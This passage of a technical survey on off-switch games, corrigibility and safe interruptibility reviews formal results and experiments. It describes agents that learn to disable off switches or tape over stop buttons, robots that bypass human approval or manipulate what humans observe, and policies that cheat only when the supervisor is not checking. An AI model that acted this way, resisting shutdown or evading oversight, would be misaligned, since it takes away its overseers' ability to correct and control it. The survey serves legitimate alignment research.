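If the human sees the row, she allows the action only in row 1, because row 2 is worth −1/2 on average. The robot always defers, and they earn 1/3 on average. If she learns only whether the row is 3, she allows the action in rows 1 and 2, which together are worth +1/4 on average. The robot then defers on A and switches itself off on B, and they earn 1/2 on average, more than when she knows the exact row.

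Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that, in this wider class of games, an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human plays optimally. A robot that has learned how a machine works may therefore have a reason to control what the human finds out about it, as well as a reason to act without her.

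### What the results leave open

All of this assumes a single round, a rational human (apart from the one who ignores the inference), free feedback, and a game whose structure both players know. With only one round, the robot can't run a test and come back, and the human can't learn from the result. Knowing the game's structure includes sharing a prior, which rules out a human with a false belief about the buttons, like the one in the earlier two-taste example. Garber and colleagues leave players with different priors to future work, and say they don't know how often games like their counterexamples arise in practice.

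The robot bypasses the human only when this raises her expected payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that shutdown incentives are worth understanding whether or not shutdown is good, and that the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. Unknown dynamics are another reason for concern. In the game, the robot's observation can be noisy, but both players know how reliable it is. A real robot that drew the wrong conclusion from its night with the espresso machine would follow the same policy and press the button without asking.

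### A separate reward for deferring

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi keeps the game and changes what the robot maximizes. He aims at *corrigibility*, which he takes from earlier work as five conditions: the robot shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent shutdown, doesn't seek it, builds only successors that also accept it, and otherwise pursues its task. The robot's utility is a weighted sum of five terms:

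1. *Deference* is +1 if the robot defers and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access* is minus the expected change in whether the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness* is +1 if everything the robot tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution* is minus the average expected change in a list of side quantities, such as whether the power supply is intact.
5. *Task* is the ordinary payoff, u_a or u_o, which lies between −B and B.

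The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease, with gaps large enough that the later terms cannot outweigh deference, truthfulness or caution. In the File Deletion Game, B is 5, and if every nonzero caution penalty is 1, weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 are enough. A robot that defers instead of acting gains 2 × 23 = 46 on the first term. It can lose at most 24 on truthfulness, 11 on caution and 10 on the task, a total of 45. An optimal robot therefore always defers, whatever it has observed. By the same kind of comparison, it is always truthful and chooses the message with the least impact.

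This robot also defers when it has legacy code. If it can't tell the human which code it has, the payoff drops from 7/4 to 1. If it can do so without a caution penalty, the human can decide correctly every time and the payoff is 2. Nayebi notes that the result holds for any pattern of information, so the reversals that Garber and colleagues found don't arise. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also notes that the approach doesn't require uncertainty about preferences. Both follow from rewarding the robot directly for deferring, since the proof then only has to show that the other terms can't outweigh that reward.

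### Does the robot need to know the dynamics?

Nayebi assumes a simulator f that returns the next hidden state given the current one, the robot's move and the human's reply. The robot can be unsure of the state but not of f. The switch-access term depends on f because a switch is defined as working if f returns a shutdown state when the robot defers and the human presses the switch. The caution term compares the robot's beliefs before and after its move, and predicting the later belief also requires f. In games with several rounds, a fixed transition rule replaces f. One could include φ in the hidden state, as above, but the robot would then need a sound belief about φ to calculate either term.

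The guarantee does allow for errors in what the robot has learned. It uses two numbers:

- ε_model, the largest difference, over all possible histories, between the robot's learned utility and the true one;
- ε_ctrl, the amount by which the robot's policy falls short of the best achievable expected utility.

In one round, the probability that the robot fails to defer, lies or incurs a caution penalty is at most

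(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)·(1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + 1/m₃),

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the margins by which the weights satisfy the conditions for deference, truthfulness and caution. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 12%. If both are 0.1, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

"Model error" here means error in the utilities, and no separate term measures error in the dynamics. A wrong f can raise ε_model through the switch-access and caution terms, or ε_ctrl through bad planning. The theorem doesn't give the size of either for a given error in f. It also requires the worst-case error over all histories, although the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which can be tiny even when a rare case is badly wrong. Suppose the robot's learned f misses one way an unfamiliar machine can do lasting damage, and the true caution penalty is 1. The utility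 for that history is then wrong by 11, which makes the bound useless.

The deference term is safer because it depends only on the robot's own move. If α₁ were 30 instead of 23, the gain from deferring would be 60. The robot could lose at most 58, even if its errors about the dynamics also made it lose the full 13 on switch access, so it would still defer in a single round. A designer can thus protect asking from errors about the dynamics, but not the robot's judgment of which actions are reversible or leave the switch working.

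### Several rounds

In the extension to several rounds, the robot can also create sub-agents, which inherit the same five terms. Nayebi proves that with no errors, and with large enough margins, the robot remains corrigible throughout. With errors, the bound on the probability of failure contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(N−1),

where N is the number of rounds and γ the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 this is about 17 for ten rounds and about 339,000 for a hundred.

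The margins must also outweigh everything the robot might gain in later rounds. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 at best, and that designers must otherwise clip the rewards. The limit appears to be stricter, because the caution margin is at most α₄ and must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes α₁, α₂, α₃ and α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest of these, γ must be below 1/9. The factor above is then more than 400 million for ten rounds, so without clipping the guarantee provides almost no assurance about a robot that has learned its utilities imperfectly.

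Nayebi gives an example in which a corrigible robot leaves the human worse off. The robot always asks, and she always approves an action worth −2, although switching off is worth −1. For a single round, he proves that the expected task payoff isn't negative if switching off has a non-negative expected value and she switches the robot off whenever this is better given what she has observed and what it has told her. A human with a false belief about the dynamics may not meet the second condition. For several rounds with learned utilities, the corresponding result requires a worst-case expected payoff of at least B in every round. Since no payoff can exceed B, this payoff must be exactly B, and the formula then permits no error.

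Checking a finished robot also depends on the dynamics. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every robot and environment, whether the robot will ever violate corrigibility. He argues that it is feasible to check a limited number of steps by running the robot repeatedly in a simulator. If the simulator has the espresso machine's buttons the wrong way round, the check tests the robot in a kitchen that works differently from the real one.

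## How the incentive to defer changes as the robot learns

A robot that works in the same kitchen for months will find out what the buttons do, and this changes what it gains by asking. In the earlier example with two kinds of coffee drinker, the right cup is worth 4, the wrong one costs 6, and the robot gives probability 0.8 to a milk drinker. To keep tastes uncertain while the robot learns about the machine, put it in a guest house where a new guest comes down each morning and four guests in five take milk. Let p be the robot's probability that φ = 1, meaning that the left button makes milky coffee. If the guests know the machine, deferring is worth 0.8 + 2.4p and pressing at once is worth 6p − 4, so

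Δ(p) = 0.8 + 2.4p − max(6p − 4, 0).

The robot can learn about φ from the guests' answers even if it never sees into the cups. Guests who know the machine are four times as likely to allow the press if φ = 1, so each "yes" from them multiplies the odds that φ = 1 by 4. Starting from even odds, one "yes" raises p to 0.8 and a second raises it to about 0.94.

| p | Value of pressing at once | Δ if guests know the machine | Δ if guests share the robot's belief |
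|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.92 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.56 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With informed guests, Δ rises with p until p = 2/3 and then falls. Below 2/3, the robot would switch itself off if it didn't defer, so deferring gains more as guests become more likely to accept what it offers. Above 2/3, the robot would press the button even if it didn't defer, so deferring gains less as there are fewer wrong cups for the guests to prevent.

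A particular piece of evidence can therefore raise Δ, but evidence about the machine can't raise it on average, because the value of deferring to informed guests is linear in p while the value of the robot's best choice on its own is convex. Evidence lowers the expected Δ by the amount it would be worth to a robot acting alone. At p = 0.9, for example, a perfect test of the button would be worth 0.4 to such a robot, so it would lower the expected Δ from 1.56 to 1.16.

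The last column is for guests who know only what the robot knows and learn from the same evidence, such as pages of a manual, so the robot learns nothing about the machine from their answers. Here learning strengthens the incentive to defer, because guests can't act on their tastes until they have some idea what the button does. The gap between the two columns comes from ignorance of the machine. It closes at p = 1, where the remaining 1.2 comes entirely from uncertainty about taste.

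### When the robot also learns what people want

Let c be the probability that a press gives this guest the right coffee. With informed guests, Δ is the smaller of 4c and 6(1 − c), which is zero when c is 0 or 1. The robot can learn that c is 0 or 1 without knowing θ and φ separately. Suppose p is 0.9 and a guest who will stay all week refuses the press on her first morning. The robot still gives probability 0.69 to the button making milky coffee, but it is certain that this guest won't like the result, so it has nothing to gain by asking her about that button again.

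When Δ is zero, the robot loses nothing by asking a perfect human, but any chance that she answers wrongly makes asking worse than not asking. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, asking new guests is worthwhile at p = 0.9 as long as ε is below about 35%. This limit falls to about 27% at p = 1, and to zero once the robot also knows the guest's taste. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when a robot is certain of the human's preferences, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

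In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot learning θ over many rounds. In each round, a Boltzmann-rational human, who sometimes makes mistakes, orders one of ten actions. The robot estimates her reward from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best under that estimate. It obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were optimal. It also earned more reward than a robot that always obeyed. They prove that the best robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational.

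In these simulations, the robot sees every feature of an action that matters to the human. When Milli and colleagues hid some of those features, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient. An unfamiliar machine could easily have an effect the robot has no feature for, such as a slow leak onto the counter. If the human refused the press because of the leak, the robot would attribute the refusal to odd tastes or poor judgment.

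Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often a simple estimate based on one order would have led it to follow that order. If its model includes the right features, this should nearly always happen, so a low rate suggests that something is missing and the robot should go on obeying. In their simulations, the test improved results for robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

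### Shutdown also ends the learning

Milli and colleagues deliberately make each round independent of what the robot did before. The robot learns only from orders, so it never has a reason to try an action just to see what happens, though it often would if it were operating an unfamiliar machine.

Suppose that pressing the button also shows the robot how long the machine takes to heat up, and that knowing this is worth V in total at later breakfasts. The press is now worth U_a + V, but the guest counts only her own cup and allows it when U_a ≥ 0. Subtracting the value of acting at once from the value of deferring gives

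Pr(U_a < 0) · (E[−U_a | U_a < 0] − V).

The robot therefore prefers not to ask when V exceeds the average harm of the actions the guest would stop. In the coffee example, each wrong cup has a harm of 6, so the robot presses without asking if V is above 6. At p = 0.9, Δ is 1.56 when V is 0, 0.78 when V is 3, and −0.52 when V is 8.

The guest starts making mistakes well before the robot stops asking. If the harms were spread evenly between 0 and 12 and V were 3, a quarter of her refusals would block an action worth allowing. The robot would still ask, because the other three quarters would prevent more harm than the lost knowledge is worth. It would stop asking only when more than half of her refusals were mistakes.

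V depends mostly on how long the robot expects to use what it learns. Knowledge worth 0.5 each morning is worth more than 6 in total if at least 13 mornings remain, or, with no end date, if the discount factor γ is above about 0.92. The robot also has much less reason to avoid asking if the switch cancels one action than if it retires the robot for good. If a refusal only delays the lesson until the next morning, when another guest is sure to allow the press, the robot loses (1 − γ)V instead of V. At a discount factor of 0.9, V would then have to exceed 60 rather than 6.

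V is usually largest at the beginning, when the robot knows least about the machine, and shrinks as the robot learns. This is awkward because people would presumably most want to be able to stop a new robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

If the guest also counted V, she would allow the press when U_a + V ≥ 0. The off-switch theorem would then apply to the sum, and Δ could not be negative. The robot could tell her what it might learn, but she would have to trust its estimate of what that knowledge is worth. A guest who leaves tomorrow also might not care about later breakfasts.

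### What a robot can learn about its own switch

The effect of the off switch is also part of the dynamics. The robot can learn what a button does by pressing it and looking in the cup, but it can't learn what the off switch does this way because it can't observe what happens after its own shutdown.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this problem for AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. (No computer could run it.) After each action, the agent receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI's hypotheses may assign probabilities to the possible percepts that add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

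L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where h is the history so far, a is the action, ν is the hypothesis and the sum runs over possible percepts e. If no percept arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and never acts again.

They prove that, for an agent that maximizes expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and where its reward is always 0. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if rewards are never negative, and seek it if they are always negative. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's behavior, but here it can make an agent that avoids death seek it, or the reverse.

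The same thing happens in the coffee example, where switching off is also worth 0. Suppose a designer adds 7 to the value of both cups but forgets to add it to the value of being off. The wrong cup is now worth +1, and at p = 0.9 Δ falls from 1.56 to −0.26, so the robot presses without asking. If the designer subtracts 5 instead, even the right cup is worth −1, and the robot switches itself off every morning. A robot that learns its rewards from experience would need to know the value of being off on the same scale, which it can't learn from its own experience.

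Martin and colleagues then consider an agent that has to estimate its risk of death. Every risky environment has a safe counterpart in which the percepts have the same relative probabilities but the agent never dies. Each time the agent survives a step, the ratio of the risky hypothesis's weight to the safe one's is multiplied by the probability of surviving that step under the risky hypothesis, so the ratio never rises.

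Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the kitchen wiring is faulty, in which case each use of the espresso machine has a 10% chance of destroying the robot. Otherwise, the machine is safe. The robot's initial estimate of the risk is therefore 5% per use. If it survives ten uses, its estimate falls to about 2.6%, and after fifty it is about 0.05%. The estimate falls this way even if the wiring is faulty, because only the robot's destruction would be evidence of a higher risk, and the robot can't update its estimate after it is destroyed.

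The reasoning is sound, because if half of all such kitchens have faulty wiring, nearly all the robots still working after fifty uses are in safe kitchens. But the few robots still working in faulty kitchens are just as confident that the wiring is safe, and they still risk a short circuit.

For AIXI, Martin and colleagues prove that the estimated risk along the agent's actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk. With a constant 10% risk, the chance of surviving forever is zero, so no robot would reach this limit, and the steady fall in estimated risk along the way is the more useful result.

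An agent that avoids a danger doesn't become confident in this way. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is like jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience fits the risky and safe hypotheses equally well, and it keeps believing that jumping might kill it. A robot that never let anyone near its off switch would likewise keep its initial beliefs about the switch.

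A robot that does let people press the switch may wrongly conclude that the switch probably doesn't work. Suppose the robot starts with a 0.9 probability that the switch is sound, meaning it works nine times in ten, and a 0.1 probability that it is dead. Whenever the switch works, the staff restart the robot from a backup made before the press, so it remembers only the presses that failed. A sound switch would be expected to fail twice in twenty presses, but after updating on those two failures alone, the robot gives the switch only an 8% chance of being sound.

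This affects whether the robot asks. In the p = 0.9 example, if the robot thinks the next press will work with probability w, deferring is worth 1.56w more than acting at once, since a guest's refusal matters only if the switch works. The gain is about 1.26 at first, 0.66 after one remembered failure and 0.12 after two. If each question reduced utility by 0.5, the robot would stop asking after the second remembered failure. It could avoid the error by allowing for the presses missing from its memory, but it would have to know how the backups work. A robot that kept its memory could instead notice from the clock that it had lost hours.

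Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard, since an agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it became capable enough, though they acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question the interpretation of the missing probability, writing that they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, some of which stop making predictions, and no algorithm can filter these out in advance. The missing probability could equally well represent total ignorance of what comes next. That may better describe a robot considering its off switch, which has no data about what follows a press and no reason to expect zero reward.

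### When trained agents ask

*The Oversight Game* reports experiments in which agents learn by trial and error when to ask an overseer. A fixed pretrained policy proposes each action. At every step the agent chooses whether to act on the proposal or ask, and the overseer simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or step in. The overseer can replace the action or shut the agent down, but only if the agent has asked. In the main experiments both players share the same penalties, a small one for each question and each intervention and a large one for each safety violation.

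In the first experiment, the proposed route across a grid led through three patches of lava that hadn't been there when the policy was trained. The overseer could recognize lava but didn't know the way, so when it stepped in, it substituted a random safe move. During training the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about half of all steps to 28%. In a variant where each player bore only its own penalties and the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking, the agent asked on about 40% of steps and the overseer stepped in on about 32%. There were still no violations, but on at least 8% of steps the agent asked and the overseer didn't step in.

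The second experiment used language models on simulated office and household tasks, such as giving party guests access to a smart lock. A second copy of the model played the human. At risky steps, the agent's rate of asking rose from about 85% to 99.4%, averaged over ten training runs. At safe steps, it fell from 40–50% to 3.9%, although one run ended at 19.3%.

So these agents ask most at the steps they have learned are dangerous. The off-switch robot has no reason to ask once it knows an action is harmful, because it can switch itself off, but the agent in the Oversight Game can't reject a proposal on its own. The more certain that agent is of the danger, the more it gains by asking. In the smart-lock task, going ahead without checking the guest list has an 80% chance of a penalty of 40, an expected loss of 32, while a question and an intervention together carry a penalty of 6.

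The language model was also instructed to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky, which probably explains why it did so 85% of the time before training. The agents lost points for violations but kept running, so they could make the same mistake several times and adjust. An agent can't learn about its own permanent shutdown this way.

*The Oversight Game* analyses a version in which stepping in always shuts the agent down. If continuing is worth v to the agent and the overseer steps in with probability q, asking is worth (1 − q)v, since being off is again worth 0. The agent already knows v, so the overseer's decision gives it no useful information, and it gains by asking only when v is negative. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking doesn't make the human worse off. For the shutdown version, one of these conditions is that continuing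 is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. The guest-house robot violates this condition whenever V is positive, because the robot counts the value of what it will learn and the guest doesn't.

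## Interruptibility of agents that learn by trial and error

In an assistance game, the robot has to find out what the human wants. In research on interruptibility, the designers usually give the robot the correct reward, and it has to learn the dynamics T by trial and error. People sometimes stop the robot while it learns, and each stop changes what it sees. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to keep these stops from distorting what the robot learns.

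"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it back in. In the robot's experience, going outside often ends with no reward, so it may learn to stay inside and sort boxes. The designers did not want this behavior, and it can arise even though they specified the reward correctly.

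### Interruptions as a change in the robot's own behaviour

Earlier proposals paid the robot compensation for the reward it lost when someone intervened. Orseau and Armstrong leave its rewards and observations alone and temporarily replace its policy. Their *interruption scheme* has three parts:

- I(h), a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the history h calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed a button on a remote control;
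- π_INT, the policy the robot follows while interrupted, such as stopping all movement;
- κ_t, a cap on the probability that the interruption takes effect at time t. (Orseau and Armstrong write θ_t for this.)

If the robot's own policy is π, it chooses action a after history h with probability

κ_t·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − κ_t·I(h))·π(a | h).

The cap κ_t is the chance that the robot obeys after a person presses the button, not the chance that she presses it. The designers build this cap into the robot.

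To define safe interruptibility, let V^π(h) be the expected discounted reward from following π after history h if nobody interrupts the robot again. The policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for every I and every π_INT, there is some sequence κ_t rising to 1 for which

V^π*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0,

where π* is the optimal policy and h_t is the history that the interrupted robot actually produced. In a weaker version, only the average of this gap over time has to go to zero. The definition places no demands on what the robot earns while people are interrupting it. It also compares the two policies from wherever the robot has ended up, so if the robot has already broken the espresso machine, the optimal policy has to make do with a broken machine too.

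A policy that earns the most reward under interruption can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong prove it with a two-state example, adapted here to a kitchen. In the pantry, the robot can polish cutlery for a reward of 0.9 per step or go to the espresso machine for a reward of 1. At the machine, it can make coffee for 1 per step or return to the pantry for 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, going to the machine and making coffee forever is worth 2, while polishing forever is worth 1.8. If someone presses the stop button whenever the robot is at the machine, and the robot obeys half the time by returning to the pantry, repeatedly going to the machine is worth only 1.6, so polishing is better. But if a robot that has settled on polishing keeps doing so after the interruptions stop, its policy is worth 0.2 less than going to the machine and making coffee.

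### Why the robot must sometimes ignore the button

A learning robot has to explore, usually by picking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action that has looked best so far. To be sure of finding the optimal policy, the robot must try every action in every state infinitely often while ε shrinks to zero. A person can prevent this by always stopping the robot at the espresso machine, because if the robot always obeys her, it will never find out what the machine does.

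Orseau and Armstrong prove that either of these schedules allows enough exploration:

- ε = c/√n and κ = 1 − c′/√n, where n counts the robot's visits to the current state;
- ε = c/log t and κ = 1 − c′/log t.

Here c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. Under the first schedule, the chance that the robot explores without being interrupted is at least cc′/n on the nth visit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the robot never stops making such moves. If the chance of ignoring the button fell like 1/n, the corresponding sum would be finite, and the robot might try some actions only a few times.

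If both constants equal 1 and a person presses the button on every visit, the robot ignores about 200 presses in its first 10,000 visits. Random exploration accounts for only about 10 of those. On the second schedule, the robot still ignores 7% of presses after a million steps. These figures are for the worst case, and κ could rise faster if the person pressed the button less often.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that the optimal policy is safely interruptible for every choice of κ, so a robot that knew the dynamics T could calculate that policy in advance and obey every press from the first day. The robot has to ignore some presses only because it does not know T, and it ignores them at random, however dangerous the action. The proof avoids this danger by assuming that the robot can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. Preventing such damage is presumably why many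 people want a stop button.

### Why interruptions bias Sarsa and not Q-learning

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that learn from experience without estimating T. Each keeps a table Q(s, a) of how much reward to expect after taking action a in state s. When the robot takes a, earns r and arrives in s′, Q-learning updates the entry by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)],

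where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over next actions a′. Sarsa uses

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next.

An interruption changes which action the robot takes, and so which table entry it updates. But for a given state s and action a, the reward r and next state s′ come from the same dynamics whether the robot or a person chose a. The Q-learning update depends on nothing else about the robot's behaviour, so interruptions change how often the robot updates each entry but not the value the entry approaches. Sarsa's update also uses the next action a′, which an interruption may have forced on the robot, so the values in its table come to reflect the interruptions.

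In the kitchen example, as κ approaches 1, the tables approach these values:

| State and action | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Pantry: polish | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Pantry: go to the machine | 2 | 1.45 |
| Machine: make coffee | 2 | 1.45 |
| Machine: return to the pantry | 1 | 0.9 |

The Q-learning robot keeps going to the machine, and the person keeps sending it back. The Sarsa robot stays in the pantry if κ exceeds 2/9.

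Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having the robot compute its update with an a′ drawn from its own uninterrupted policy, instead of the action it was forced to take. This version, *Safe-Sarsa*, approaches the same values as Q-learning. The proofs for both algorithms require a finite world, bounded rewards, suitably shrinking learning rates and enough exploration.

### Arbitrary computable environments

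Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for a robot that might face any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They use an agent designed by Lattimore and Hutter, which goes through a list of all the possible environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. It also occasionally explores at random, in bursts that get longer over time. The idealized agent AIXI would not work here, because without extra exploration it can fail to become optimal even on the weaker, averaged criterion.

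The proof goes roughly as follows. The robot discards environments that conflict with its history and never discards the true one, so it eventually settles on one environment. Suppose this environment is wrong in a way that makes the robot keep losing reward. Then some short sequence of actions would expose the error. Because long, uninterrupted bursts of exploration keep occurring, the robot will eventually follow that sequence by chance and discard the environment, which contradicts its having settled on it.

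Orseau and Armstrong changed the probability of starting a burst from 1/t to roughly 1/√t, which lets κ rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With the original probability, κ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), so the robot would still ignore 38% of presses after a million steps.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" presents an idealized reinforcement learning agent as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent will resist shutdown. The agent shows that resistance doesn't follow from intelligence alone. But no computer could run it, and the guarantee is about averages in the limit. The theorem also covers only deterministic environments, which excludes one containing a coffee machine that fails at random.

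### Agents with an off switch they can disable

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two practical learning systems on a small map of a warehouse in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent has to walk to a goal through a narrow corridor. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, which then stays there losing points until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruptions. Pressing it adds about four steps to the route and removes the 50% chance of losing well over 100 points.

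After a million training steps, A2C, which adjusts its policy directly towards actions that led to more reward, had learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, ignored the button, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But to get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that when the agent tried to go left and the interruption made it go up, the program recorded "up". If the program had recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that going left often fails in that cell.

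A second map shows the drawback, because the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to some gold. Drinking it earns 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update learned to avoid it.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) put both problems into one model in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They add a function P_A(a | π, s) to a Markov decision process, giving the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. P_A can represent a stop button or a damaged motor. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent proceed.

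An agent can avoid having its actions modified in two ways. It can steer the world towards states where nobody modifies them, for example by disabling a switch, or it can change its policy so that the supervisor lets its actions through. An algorithm that searches for the policy with the most reward has an incentive to do both. Q-learning and *virtual Sarsa*, which uses the same repair as Safe-Sarsa, have neither incentive, whatever form P_A takes. Ordinary Sarsa, or *empirical Sarsa*, takes future modifications into account but ignores the one affecting its present action. It therefore has only the first incentive, and for some forms of P_A it has no stable solution.

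They trained four algorithms on versions of the two maps and on a third test, in which the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, it earns 0 for honest work and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 and 3 respectively. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose. If it reaches reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which earns it −3.

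| Algorithm | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? | Policy in the third test | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, cheats in both | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses simulation, cheats in both | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses reality, cheats only there | 2.7 |

An honest agent would expect 1.8 in the third test. Evolution strategies, which search for policies by their total reward, found the policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is checking. Q-learning did worst, but Langlois and Everitt say its behaviour is arguably preferable because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

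Leike and colleagues attributed the results on their maps to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (*on-policy*) or about the best policy (*off-policy*). Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores modifications, so this distinction cannot fully explain the results. An algorithm's response to modifications depends on the equation it is designed to satisfy. REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method related to A2C, behaved differently from all four algorithms in a further test. Langlois and Everitt leave its behaviour to future work.

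### Recording an interruption in a learned model

A robot that estimates T and plans with it faces the same choice. In the pantry and espresso machine example, a robot that obeys half of the constant button presses can now also tape over the button while it polishes. The step in which it does so earns 0.85 instead of 0.9, and nobody can interrupt the robot afterwards.

If the robot records the action it *proposed*, its model treats the interruption as part of the dynamics and predicts that making coffee fails half the time and moves the robot to the pantry. If it instead records the action it *executed*, the same history contains successful attempts to make coffee and successful returns to the pantry, so the model matches the true T however often people press the button.

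| What the robot records | Polish forever | Go to the machine | Tape over the button, then make coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.85 |
| Executed action | 1.8 | 2 | 1.85 |

The first robot tapes over the button, while the second leaves it alone. The first would tape over it whenever interruptions succeeded more than about 16% of the time. It doesn't have to dislike being stopped to do this, because it treats the button simply as a fault in the espresso machine.

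Recording the executed action is not enough if the robot also learns to predict the interruptions. A planner that had the true T, and predicted that someone would override half of its choices at the machine, would tape over the button too. To avoid this, it has to leave the overrides out of its plans. The agent in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) is designed to do this. It learns a model of the real world, builds a second model without the stop mechanism, finds the best action in that second model and performs it in the real world. Even if its model of the real world describes the stop button exactly, it gains nothing in its plans by preventing a press.

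In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) hide the interruption from the agent. While an operator moves the agent's body away, the agent continues in a simulation where it still earns reward, and it returns to the real world once its body is back in place. In a simple grid experiment, the agent earned 9,967 points, the theoretical maximum. If the dynamics are unknown, however, whoever builds the simulation doesn't know them either, and the agent will also learn the simulator's errors.

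The whisky problem can also be solved in these terms. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent could behave correctly on both maps if designers had it record drunken moves as part of the world and interruptions as changes to its action. This works only when the change depends on the action the agent proposed and not on the rest of its policy. It also requires someone to sort the disturbances in advance. If a robot's arm stops halfway to the espresso machine, a person may have pressed the button or steam may have damaged the motor. The robot should learn to avoid steam but not people. A robot that is still learning the dynamics can't be expected to tell these apart unless the stop button also sends it a signal.

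A signal can also help because a robot that can't see the whole state relies on memory, and an interruption fills that memory with the results of actions the robot would not have chosen. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulated drones flying among other aircraft. After a pilot or safety system briefly took over the steering, the drone's memory contained less usable information about its task, and the risk of a collision rose. They redesigned the memory to take account of interruptions, and the best design reduced collisions after an interruption by 74% without worsening uninterrupted flights. A robot may therefore fly better if it knows when someone has overridden it, but the same knowledge could help a reward-maximizing robot learn to avoid overrides.

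### Several learners at once

When several robots learn together, interruptions to one robot can become part of another's dynamics. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, despite a small penalty. Adam can still brake, but he is now afraid to, even when there is snow on the road.

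The original definition compares a policy with the optimal one, and with several learners there may be no single optimal policy for any of them. El Mhamdi and colleagues define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by the learning process instead, with two conditions:

1. Some schedule κ_t rising to 1 still lets the robots try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the present Q-tables, the state and the action, the probabilities of the next Q-tables do not depend on κ_t.

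Robots that see and record everyone's actions provably meet both conditions if they explore enough and use an update like Q-learning's. But they need much larger tables. With five robots that have four actions each, every table needs 1,024 entries per state, compared with four for a robot that records only its own actions.

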